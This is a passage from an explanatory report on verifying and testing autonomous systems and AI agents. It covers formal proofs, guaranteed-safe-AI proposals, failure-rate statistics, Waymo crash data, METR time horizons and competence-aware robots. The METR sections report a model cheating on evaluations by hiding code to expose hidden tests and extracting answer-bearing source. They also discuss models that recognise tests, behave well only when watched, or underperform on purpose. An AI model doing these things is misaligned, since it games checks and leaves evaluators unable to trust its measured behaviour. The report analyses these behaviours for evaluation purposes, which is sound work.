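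Amazon's newer Nitro Isolation Engine keeps customers' virtual machines apart on shared computers. For this component, Amazon used Isabelle, in which people guide the proof in more detail. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Becker, Chong and colleagues, 2026) reports about 330,000 lines of models and proofs. These cover the main operations for managing virtual machines, but not yet other functions such as managing attached devices. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has made the component available on all its servers with Graviton5 processors, so customers rely on verified and unverified functions together.

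### Tools, teams and unreported failures

Donaldson sorts the obstacles to formal methods into four problems of scale: proofs, algorithms, tools and teams. The length and upkeep of the seL4 proof are problems of proof scale. Algorithmic scale covers state explosion and unpredictable solvers. He met problems of this kind in GPUVerify, a tool that checks whether a graphics processor program's threads can interfere with one another's data. Thousands of threads may run at once, but interference always involves two, so the tool checks an arbitrary pair and makes almost no assumptions about the rest. This dealt with the number of threads, but the solvers remained unpredictable. Switching solvers could change the running time greatly, and simplifying a program sometimes made it much slower to verify.

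Tool scale is the work of making a method run on real code, with its many dialects, libraries and build systems. Donaldson cites the developers of Coverity, a commercial code analyser, who had trouble getting it even to read all the versions of C their customers used. Team scale is the shortage of people who know the methods and the difficulty of dividing a proof among them. Members of the seL4 project wrote that the interfaces between parts of a proof are rarely small or stable.

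Published reports probably understate these problems, because a team that gives up after three years has much less reason to write a paper than one with a success to report. Chakarov and colleagues, for example, call their project "a major success story". Donaldson is more candid than most, and recalls a colleague in formal methods who advised him to change field if he wanted his work to have an impact. The reports are good evidence that expert teams can verify about 10,000 lines of carefully designed code, but readers cannot tell from them what share of attempts succeed. Less experienced teams may also need more person-years than the reports give. The reports are more convincing about difficulties, such as Amazon's delays, because the teams had little reason to exaggerate them.

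### Proofs written by language models

A language model can now do much of the work that made these projects so expensive. Its mistakes waste time but do no other harm as long as a reliable checker rejects every wrong proof. Donaldson had never used the proof assistant Lean before AI helped him prove a theorem about random data generation and Turing machines. For him, the improvement of late 2025 came with Claude Opus 4.5. This is only one expert's account, and he does not estimate how long the proof would have taken without AI.

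*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, September 2025) tested language models on shorter programs. The models received formal specifications and had to write programs with proofs. They succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean. Each language had a different set of problems, so the gaps do not come from the languages alone. More capable models have appeared since then.

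In *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification*, Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues (2026) tested a narrower skill. Their models received existing C programs and had to supply loop invariants, which are facts that stay true each time a loop repeats and are strong enough to prove the required property. A verifier checked each suggestion and returned the result to the model. With GPT-OSS-120B, a model that runs on a single local machine, the system solved 431 of 499 problems, so teams that cannot send their code to an outside company can also use AI for this work. An ordinary search without any language model had already solved 75 of the problems. That search helped the weakest model most, raising its total from 307 to 342.

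Results on short programs don't prove that a model could maintain something like seL4, where one change may affect thousands of proof steps. But Donaldson sees growing evidence that models are good at repairing proofs, and he thinks the argument of DeMillo and his colleagues would be much weaker if repair became largely automatic. He also expects AI to make it easier to build prototype tools and learn a proof assistant. He is less hopeful about algorithmic scale, because a language model cannot reduce the number of states in a system, though it could still adjust a solver's settings after an update breaks a proof.

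The British research agency ARIA is paying teams to find out how far this can go. In May 2026, its Safeguarded AI programme called for production-grade security components with machine-checked proofs, built with AI as a central tool. One project it funds is Keystone, in which Donaldson and colleagues at Imperial College London and EPFL plan to verify the software that runs language models for many users at once. The software's specification is unusually clear because a language model's next token is a mathematical function of its weights and the preceding text. Engineers speed up this calculation with complicated methods for sharing memory and grouping requests, and Keystone aims to prove that the fast version computes the same function. Such a proof would not show that the model's answers are true or harmless.

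### Errors in the specification

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) lists three ways a security proof can fail. Its logic may be wrong, its assumptions may be unrealistic, or the property may not mean what people thought it meant. A proof checker rules out only the first. For example, if a specification requires only that a drone never hits a wall, a controller that never takes off satisfies it.

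seL4 itself provides a less obvious example. Suppose a specification lets the kernel set a value that program A can read to either 0 or 1. Code that sets it to 0 when program B's secret bit is 1, and to 1 otherwise, meets the specification perfectly and reveals the secret to A. The original specification of seL4 left some choices open in this way, so the proof that the kernel met it did not show that the kernel kept secrets. To prove confidentiality, the team had to remove the visible choices, change how the kernel schedules programs and repair the earlier proofs. This took about 41 person-months, and only half of that went into the confidentiality proofs themselves.

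Amazon's engineers checked their specification in several ways. They proved that it had 52 expected properties, such as that a rule denying access always overrides one that grants it. They also made the specification executable and compared it with the old software on generated requests, which exposed 13 differences. Finally, they ran the new software alongside the old on real traffic. This revealed seven more mismatches, all of which came from the specification rather than the proofs or tools. In one case, the engineers had left milliseconds out of dates to keep the proofs simple, but some access decisions depended on them. The last version agreed with the old software on 10^15 requests.

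These checks worked so well because the old software supplied a right answer for every request. The designers of a new drone have no such reference. They can test whether a specification has unintended consequences, but no tool can determine whether it leaves out something people need. Such omissions matter more if AI also writes the specification, because a model that cannot prove a strong property might replace it with a weaker one that it can prove. People then have to compare the specification with what they wanted, which takes less time than reviewing all the AI's code but still requires expertise.

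### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

Some researchers hope to extend this approach from software to what AI systems do in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be probabilistic, such as at most one collision in a million flights. David Dalrymple also set up the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA.

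The strongest objection is that nobody has an adequate model of most physical and social environments. If engineers think there is a 1% chance that their model of a tunnel is seriously wrong, they can only conclude that the risk of a collision is at most about 1%, even if the proof gives one in a million. A better proof would hardly change the 1% figure. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that the threats people worry about most are too complex to model. For example, to prove that a DNA synthesiser can never make anything harmful, engineers would have to predict what any DNA sequence could do in a human body. Modelling how millions of people respond to a persuasive chatbot would be at least as hard.

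Even an operating-system kernel's environment is hard to model completely. The confidentiality theorem for seL4 does not cover how long operations take or the state of the processor's caches, because the machine model omits them. Klein and colleagues warned that programs could leak information through both. In 2018, researchers published the Spectre and Meltdown attacks, which use cache timing to read secrets on common processors.

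For robots and vehicles, the model also depends on what the sensors detect. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) favour explicit world models of objects and their relations, because engineers can verify plans against them. But they point out that noisy sensors, hidden objects and unfamiliar conditions introduce errors into these models, and that better perception alone cannot remove all the uncertainty. They therefore recommend that world models include estimates of their own uncertainty, and that engineers do not treat the models as the truth.

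Proponents of guaranteed safe AI reply that a world model can be useful without being exact. It can include uncertainty, for example by allowing any draught up to a certain strength, so that the proof holds for all of them. Engineers rely on approximate models with safety margins when they build bridges and aircraft. A system can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a safe fallback when they differ. AI may also help scientists build better models.

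These replies are persuasive where engineers understand the relevant physics and can leave a wide margin, as they often can for a power grid or a drone in a known corridor. They are weaker for open environments. A model that allowed for every possible rockfall would rule out all flight, and a fallback only helps if the system detects the error in time. Narrower specifications avoid some of the difficulty. For instance, a manufacturer could prove, without modelling the human body, that its DNA synthesiser only makes sequences from an approved list. Biologists would still have to decide which sequences belong on the list.

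## Testing from outside with road records and task suites

A proof about a drone flying through a tunnel is only as good as the model of the tunnel it relies on. Engineers who lack a good model can instead run the whole system and count its failures. How much they learn depends mainly on how rare a failure they want to rule out.

### How much failure-free testing a claim needs

The statistical bound for language models came from (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of n independent tests without a failure. Setting this chance to 5% gives the number of flawless flights after which engineers can be 95% confident that a drone's failure rate is below p:

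(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The approximation works for small p because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p. The same rule holds for continuous operation, with hours or miles in place of flights.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Failure-free operation needed | How long that takes |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than one failure in 1,000 flights | 3,000 flights | A month of non-stop 15-minute flights |
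| Fewer than one accident per million hours | 3 million hours | 342 years for one vehicle |
| Fewer deaths per mile than US drivers | 275 million miles | 12.5 years for 100 vehicles |
| Fewer than one failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours | 342,000 years for one system |

The figure of 275 million miles comes from *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation. They used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and imagined cars that drive day and night at 25 miles an hour. This figure holds only if nobody dies. After one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles, and after two to about 580 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because that precision requires nearly a hundred deaths.

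One failure per billion hours is a common limit in civil aviation for faults that could destroy an airliner. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded that testing cannot establish such a rate. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the test would take 34 years. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that if someone starts with almost no information about a system's failure rate and then sees it run for t hours without a failure, they should put its chance of surviving another s hours at about t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another 1,000 is about 50%, and the chance of surviving another 9,000 is about 10%.

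### What the rule assumes

The rule requires independent trials, unchanged software, and test conditions like those of use. A thousand flights along the same clear corridor provide far less evidence than a thousand independent trials, because a drone that gets through once will almost certainly get through again. Copies of a system don't fail independently either. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues warn in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (US Institute for Defense Analyses, 2018) that machines with the same design and training are likely to share failure modes, so a whole fleet could fail at once.

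Each software update restarts the count, unless engineers can show that the update does not affect the failure they care about. In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, Sifakis and Harel (2022) note that manufacturers can change critical software over the air, which breaks with standard engineering practice. Leahy and colleagues suggest that a system could rerun simulations or tests on itself after a change, but engineers would then have to verify the component that runs them.

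To choose representative test conditions, engineers need to know how often each situation occurs in use. Sparrow and colleagues think engineers probably won't know this for autonomous systems, even when no adversary is looking for weak spots. If a drone completes 3,000 flights in dry months, the rule gives a bound for dry months but not for the first wet week, when water loosens the rock.

### Getting more from each test

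Rare-event simulation makes dangerous situations more common than they are in real use, then corrects the results for the difference. Suppose a rock falls into the drone's path on one flight in 100,000, and the drone hits it one time in ten. A million ordinary simulated flights would contain about one such crash. If engineers put a falling rock into every flight, 1,000 flights would contain about 100 crashes. They then multiply the 10% crash rate by the real frequency of rockfalls to get an estimate of one crash per million flights, with a margin of error of about 20%. More generally, they weight each result by the probability of its situation in real use divided by its probability in the simulation. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained simulated drivers to make dangerous moves at critical moments, and reported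 that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

The method assumes that the simulator is accurate, that engineers know how often rocks fall, and that they have thought of every important danger. If rocks fall ten times as often as the engineers believe, the true crash rate is ten times their estimate. If the drone also crashes in thick dust and the simulator has no dust, the estimate leaves out those crashes.

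Scenario coverage means choosing tests that include every situation of some type. With twenty conditions that are each present or absent, eight well-chosen scenarios can cover every combination of any *two* conditions. This works if failures need no more than two conditions to coincide, but all eight tests could miss a crash that needs dust, a low battery and a draught together. Coverage also doesn't give a failure rate, because it doesn't account for how often the situations occur.

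Engineers can also combine tests with prior evidence, but the result depends heavily on which faults they consider possible. Suppose they are 90% confident, from analysis and earlier systems, that a drone fails at most once in a million flights. If the only alternative is a fault that causes one failure in 1,000 flights, then 3,000 flights without a failure raise their confidence above 99%. If the alternative is one failure in 100,000 flights, the same test leaves their confidence at about 90%.

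Sparrow and colleagues describe a precedent for relying on prior evidence. The US military fields systems that contain explosives after analyses put the chance of a catastrophe below one in a million or one in ten million, although nobody could confirm such numbers by testing. These analyses often multiply the failure rates of separate parts. Two obstacle detectors that each fail on one flight in 10,000 would both fail on one flight in 100 million if their failures were independent. But if dust blinds both in 1% of the cases in which one fails, both would fail on about one flight in a million. Butler and Finelli argued that testing cannot establish independence at such low rates either.

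### Why whole systems need simulation

Sifakis and Harel argue that simulation and testing are the only realistic way to validate a whole autonomous system, whether engineers wrote its decision rules by hand or trained them. They accept that proofs can cover trusted components, but say engineers lack adequate models of whole systems, in which many agents move, interact and meet people. Their argument rests on the current state of the art, so better models could change the conclusion. It also doesn't imply that simulation is sufficient.

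They object to the industry's habit of treating a low risk per simulated mile as nearly a guarantee of safety. A million simulated miles on an empty road say little about a busy junction, so testers have to explain how simulated miles relate to real ones. Sifakis and Harel propose three connected tools:

1. A simulator calculates how the vehicles and their surroundings change at each step.
2. A scenario generator steers the simulation towards risky or unexplored situations.
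3. A monitor checks each run against precise rules, such as a minimum distance between vehicles, and sends its findings back to the generator.

The rules require a simulator that represents the facts they mention, such as which vehicle is in which lane. Many industrial simulators run on game software, which looks realistic but may not track such facts in a form a monitor can use.

Testers can save work by grouping situations that should lead to the same verdict. For example, three cars in a row in one lane may pose the same problem on many different roads if their speeds and distances are similar. One test represents the whole group if the grouping is right. Sifakis and Harel acknowledge that nobody has a good measure of how much such tests cover. Testers of ordinary software can measure the share of the code that their tests run, but there is no complete list of traffic situations from which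 to calculate a similar share.

### Testing the quality of a decision

Outcomes alone are also a poor guide to what went wrong. If the mine drone flies into a fallen rock, its camera software may have missed the rock, its prediction of its own path may have been wrong, or it may have predicted the collision correctly and still selected a bad route. Sparrow and colleagues call these stages perception, reasoning and selection. They recommend recording what passes between the stages so that testers can compare the machine's representation of its surroundings with what was actually there, and its choice with the mission's goals.

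A system's information can be correct but incomplete. A car that measures only the grip of its wheels may brake badly on ice, even if every measurement is right, because it has no data on temperature or recent weather. Another sensor might fix this, but better reasoning would not. A learned component may also fail because of its training data. An image classifier whose only examples of cats are house cats and tigers may miss a cougar even if its code has no errors.

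Testers then have to decide whether a fault can be fixed. Sparrow and colleagues use the example of a Doppler radar, which detects motion. If it misses fast targets, engineers should be able to repair it. If it misses slow targets, they can make it more sensitive, but it will then produce more false alarms from things like wind. A stationary target may look exactly like its background, in which case no setting will help. For many autonomous systems, nobody has a theory that predicts which faults can be repaired, which involve a tradeoff, and which can't be fixed.

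Outside testers often lack the access this approach requires, and the stages are not cleanly separate in some learned systems. The report proposes the method but does not include a trial comparing it with ordinary testing. According to the report, researchers can assess decisions in particular scenarios but have no theory for assessing them in general.

### The safety record of driverless taxis

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, has now driven enough miles for some of these calculations. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its crashes with an estimate of the crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

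| Outcome | Reduction reported by Waymo | Implied crashes, Waymo against human estimate | Approximate 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 185 against 1,026 | 79% to 84% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% | 6 or 7 against 92 | 85% to 97% |
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 3 against 58 | 85% to 99% |

The last two columns are calculated from the percentages and the number of crashes that Waymo says it avoided. The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's own crash count but not for uncertainty in the human estimate. Waymo bases that estimate on police reports and applies a 32% correction for injury crashes that people never report. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about three-quarters.

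In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, separately compared 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human-driven miles from the same places and years. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate implies only about 64 crashes, so chance alone could put the 68% reduction anywhere from 60% to 76%. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that injury crashes were 81% less frequent, close to Waymo's own figure.

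Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, though the Austin sample was small. An average over several cities is therefore a poor forecast of the crash rate in a new one.

The IIHS researchers also had to decide which crashes to count. Companies must report even slight contact to the federal government, but human drivers often don't report it. The researchers judged that a reasonable person would have called the police about only 22% of 736 reported automated-vehicle crashes. A stricter or looser judgement would change the 68%. The researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because it voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, which companies aren't required to do.

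In Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), critics also object that the comparison mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking, because Waymo's cars are new and carry expensive sensors while the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers. This is a good objection to the claim that the software drives better than an alert person in a modern car, but it matters less to a city that wants to know whether replacing its present traffic would reduce injuries. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, adds that combined statistics can hide unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents.

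Deaths are still too rare to judge separately. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles, and even a record with no deaths over that distance would fall just short of their threshold. The national rate is also a poor benchmark because it includes motorways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers only city streets. The 271 million miles also span several years of software versions. Over the 50 million miles that Waymo added between March and June, drivers at the national rate would have a 58% chance of no deaths, so a quarter without a death would provide almost no evidence about the newest version.

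### Time horizons for language-model agents

Miles are a natural unit of exposure for driving, but a general-purpose agent's runs are harder to compare because it may fix a typing error in one and rebuild a database in the next. The research organisation METR uses the time people need for a task as a common scale. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time skilled people need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

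METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For tasks without reliable human times, it uses estimates. An agent then attempts each task six times, and a program scores most of the work automatically. Finally, METR fits a falling S-shaped curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

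P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the formula gives one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people when they succeed. Nor does the horizon mean that an agent can replace an experienced employee for two hours, because METR's professionals were new to each task, like a contractor on the first day. Someone who knew the project would often need less time.

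### From 50% to 80% reliability

An owner who cannot check every result needs a success rate well above 50%. In *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025) noted that when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes. These two points imply k ≈ 0.81, which we can use to extend the curve to higher success rates.

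| Required success rate | Longest task, in human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 95% | 4 minutes |
| 99% | 30 seconds |

The last three rows are extrapolations, and METR declines to publish a 99% horizon. To measure one, it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the result. If scoring errors made 2% of tasks impossible, for example, even a perfect agent could not reach 99%. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, because the trends at 50% and 80% are alike.

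The 50% figure also combines different kinds of uncertainty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would help only with those mixed cases. The time a task takes people is therefore a rough guide to whether an agent can do that particular task.

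### Why METR's suite reached its ceiling

The curve can locate the 50% point only if the suite has enough tasks that the agent fails. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. In a progress report the next month, METR (2026) described the new suite as nearly saturated, and by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

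The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June shows how little evaluators could then learn from the longest tasks. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

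| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which suits an employer who wants the work done as instructed. This may underestimate the model's skill, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating attempts as successes measures the ability to get a high score by any means. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR regards none of the three resulting values as robust. To judge whether the model was far ahead of others, METR relied instead on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, so much of its judgment rested on prior evidence.

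### Flawed tasks and models that recognise a test

Errors in the tasks can distort a score without any cheating. When METR revised its suite, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed 53 others, usually because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was faulty or there was an easy way to cheat. Thirteen of the changes affected only the estimate of how long a task takes a human. On the new suite, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the changed tasks and to random variation. The estimated doubling time of horizons since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although the models had not changed.

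Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, threatens the assumption that test conditions resemble use. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well when it does. If it passes 1,000 tests, only about 100 of them are evidence of how it behaves in use. Testers who apply the 3/p rule will report a failure rate below 0.3%, but the evidence supports only a bound of 3%. If the model recognises every test, the evidence supports no bound. A model could also fail on purpose to hide an ability, which would make its score too low.

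METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its test environment, but did not measure how much this changed its results. METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse behaviour. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would have to consider whether it had improved or learned to avoid detection. METR says that tests before release cannot determine which is true without deep access to the developer's internal systems. Sparrow and colleagues made a similar case for examining how a decision is made. METR could read the model's raw reasoning, but under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve the report. METR says that OpenAI's review did not change the report's conclusions.

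### From checkable tasks to ordinary work

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new task suite that METR published in November 2026. The suite includes more open-ended and much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on an account in *MIT Technology Review*. Models continued to improve exponentially on some tasks but did worse where success depended on judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in *The Information* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working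 week, with time horizons doubling every 3.6 months. That figure is third-hand, so it is weak evidence until it is checked against METR's own data.

Agents' time horizons are much shorter on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete the company's researchers' tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. If METR's curve also fits these tasks, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, while the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80% estimates lie far outside the range of the data, so they are very rough.

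In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do at work, especially at 80% reliability. He attributes this to a selection effect, in that tasks a program can score are usually tidier than ordinary work. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs and has found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result. The gap between agents' performance on tests and at work is therefore real, but its size is uncertain because OpenAI's success rates and task lengths are estimates, and its researchers may give agents different work as the agents improve. OpenAI's data also support METR's finding that the length of tasks agents can complete at 50% reliability is growing rapidly.

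A single horizon also hides large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that run OpenAI's models. A manager who assigns work by length alone would trust the agents too much with some tasks and too little with others, unless the agents could reliably estimate their own chances of success.

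## Experiments with systems that estimate their own competence

External tests measure a system's average performance in the situations that testers chose, but an owner also needs to know whether the system can cope with its current situation. A drone that succeeded on 99% of its test flights may still be about to fly into dust, which no test included. Often nobody is there to judge the danger, but the drone's computer has the latest sensor readings. Researchers have therefore tried to build systems that estimate their own chance of success and hand over to a person when that chance is too low.

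Such estimates need two properties, calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that stated confidence matches the actual success rate, so about 80% of the tasks rated at 80% succeed. Discrimination means giving higher confidence to tasks that will succeed than to tasks that will fail. A system that succeeds on 70% of its tasks and rates every task at 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates are useless for choosing between tasks. Researchers often measure discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

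### When to ask for help

If a person would always handle the situation correctly, a system should act alone when

chance of failure × cost of failure < cost of asking, including delay.

Suppose the mine drone reaches a dusty stretch while its radio link still works. A crash would cost $10,000. Asking the operator for help would take $5 of the operator's time. The drone would also spend two of its 15 minutes of flight hovering, so part of the scan would have to be repeated later for $95. Asking would therefore cost $100, so the drone should fly on alone only if its chance of crashing is below 1%.

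If the true chance of a crash is 3%, flying on costs $300 on average, so the drone should ask. But if it underestimates the chance at 0.5%, it will expect to lose only $50 and fly on, which costs $200 more on average than asking. Whether asking is worthwhile also depends on the operator. If the drone would still crash 2.5% of the time after asking, asking prevents only $50 of expected losses and isn't worth the $100 it costs.

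When the drone has only two seconds to choose, no operator could answer a question in time, so the drone has to predict trouble early enough to ask.

### Planning with levels of autonomy

*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) builds this choice into the planner. Its main example has four levels of autonomy.

| Level | What the person does | Feedback the system can receive |
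|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Performs the action | None |
| Verified | Decides beforehand whether to allow it | Approval or disapproval |
| Supervised | Watches and can take over | Override or none |
| Unsupervised | Nothing | None |

The planner solves a Markov decision process in which each action has a level of autonomy and each state includes the level used last. It minimises the total cost of the actions, the levels and the person's effort, using past feedback to estimate how likely the person is to approve or override each action in each state. An autonomy profile lists the levels the system may use, and the system must get a person's permission before it tries any other.

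Suppose a delivery robot can open a door at a cost of 1, asking a person for approval costs 3, and having the person open the door costs 10. If the person approves half the time and opens the door after refusing, asking costs 3 + (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 10) = 8.5 on average, which is less than the 10 for leaving every door to the person. But the person may approve every light door and refuse every heavy one. A robot that considered weight would then ask only about light doors, at a cost of 4 each, and leave heavy ones to the person, at a cost of 10 each. If the two are equally common, the average cost is 7.

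*Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to find such missing features. If a person's feedback about the same state looks random, the system searches its unused sensor data for a feature that predicts the feedback. It adds the feature if doing so improves predictions on data it has set aside.

The paper tested the method on a simulated campus, where a robot had to cross roads and open doors. At first, the robot considered only the traffic and whether a door was open. The simulated person also considered visibility, door size and whether a door opened by pushing or pulling, and gave random feedback 5% of the time. Door colour was irrelevant but potentially misleading, because it matched door size in one building. When the robot's destinations varied, it eventually chose the best level in nearly every state. A version that could not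 add features improved by only a few percentage points. On a fixed route, the robot crossed only one road and never discovered that visibility mattered.

Basich and colleagues define competence as the optimal level of autonomy given perfect knowledge of how the person would respond. Competence therefore depends on both the robot and the person, so the same robot is less "competent" under a more cautious supervisor. The method also assumes that the person understands the robot well enough to stop any action it cannot perform. If a supervisor approves flights into dust because the last ten went well, the robot will learn that it can fly in dust. The experiment could not reveal this problem because it assumed that the simulated person's judgement was correct.

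### Five factors of machine self-confidence

A system can also examine its own planning instead of learning from a supervisor. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) divides this examination into five factors.

| Factor | Question | Example for the mine drone |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with intent | Did the system interpret the request correctly? | Does the scan include side tunnels? |
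| Model validity | Does its model match what it observes? | Does it drift as much as predicted? |
| Solver quality | Are its planning shortcuts good enough? | Is a quick route nearly as good as a carefully planned one? |
| Expected outcome | How good are the likely results? | How much battery charge will remain? |
| Past experience | How did similar tasks go? | Did earlier flights in this tunnel succeed? |

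The paper gives full calculations for solver quality and expected outcome. To assess the expected outcome, the system simulates its plan many times and compares each result with a standard that a person has set. Let G be the average gain above the standard and L the average shortfall below it, both averaged over all the runs. The score is

(G − L)/(G + L),

which ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose the standard is a two-minute battery reserve. If 80% of simulated flights end with three minutes more than this and 20% with two minutes less, then G = 2.4, L = 0.4, and the score is 0.71. If half the flights end with six minutes more and half with one minute less, the score is also 0.71, although far more flights miss the standard. The score is therefore not a probability of success, and an operator who reads it as one could make a bad decision. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge such ambiguities.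 They suggest using the odds of success instead when only success or failure matters.

Solver quality compares the system's planner with a trusted one that uses more time or computing power. For each planner, the method considers the distribution of total rewards its plans earn, and approximates it by a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. With c for the candidate planner and t for the trusted one, the distance H between the curves is given by

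H² = 1 − √(2σ_cσ_t/(σ_c² + σ_t²)) × exp(−(μ_c − μ_t)²/(4(σ_c² + σ_t²))).

The method multiplies H by √(|μ_c − μ_t|/R), where R is the range of rewards across many tasks, so that small differences count for little. The result is positive if the candidate has the higher mean and negative otherwise. (The paper's printed formula reverses the sign, but its explanation and examples use the sign given here.) If a quick candidate planner averages 60 points, the trusted one averages 70, both have a standard deviation of 10, and R is 100, then H is 0.34 and the result is −0.11. An S-shaped function converts the result to a scale from 0 to 2, on which 1 means the planners are equally good.

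The system uses the quick planner because it doesn't have time to run the trusted one on a new task. The method therefore trains a model in advance to predict the trusted planner's rewards from features of the task. Israelsen and colleagues trained neural networks to do this on 341 random road networks, where a simulated doughnut truck had to cross each network without being caught by a motorcycle gang.

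Other tests compared planners directly on two road networks and showed that competence can depend on scale. With 13 junctions, planners that looked six or more steps ahead did about as well as the trusted planner, which looked nine ahead. With 45 junctions, the trusted planner looked 25 steps ahead, and planners that looked seven or ten ahead did far worse. Looking further ahead did not always help, however. On the larger network, a planner that looked one step ahead scored 0.83 and beat those that looked four to 19 ahead, possibly because the longer-range planners detected danger and hesitated but did not look far enough ahead to escape it.

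The two scores can also distinguish a poor planner from a hard task. In one test, the truck had an optimal plan but the gang still caught it slightly more than half the time, so its expected-outcome score was negative. More planning would not have helped, so a supervisor would have had to change the task or accept the risk.

### Robot estimates before and during missions

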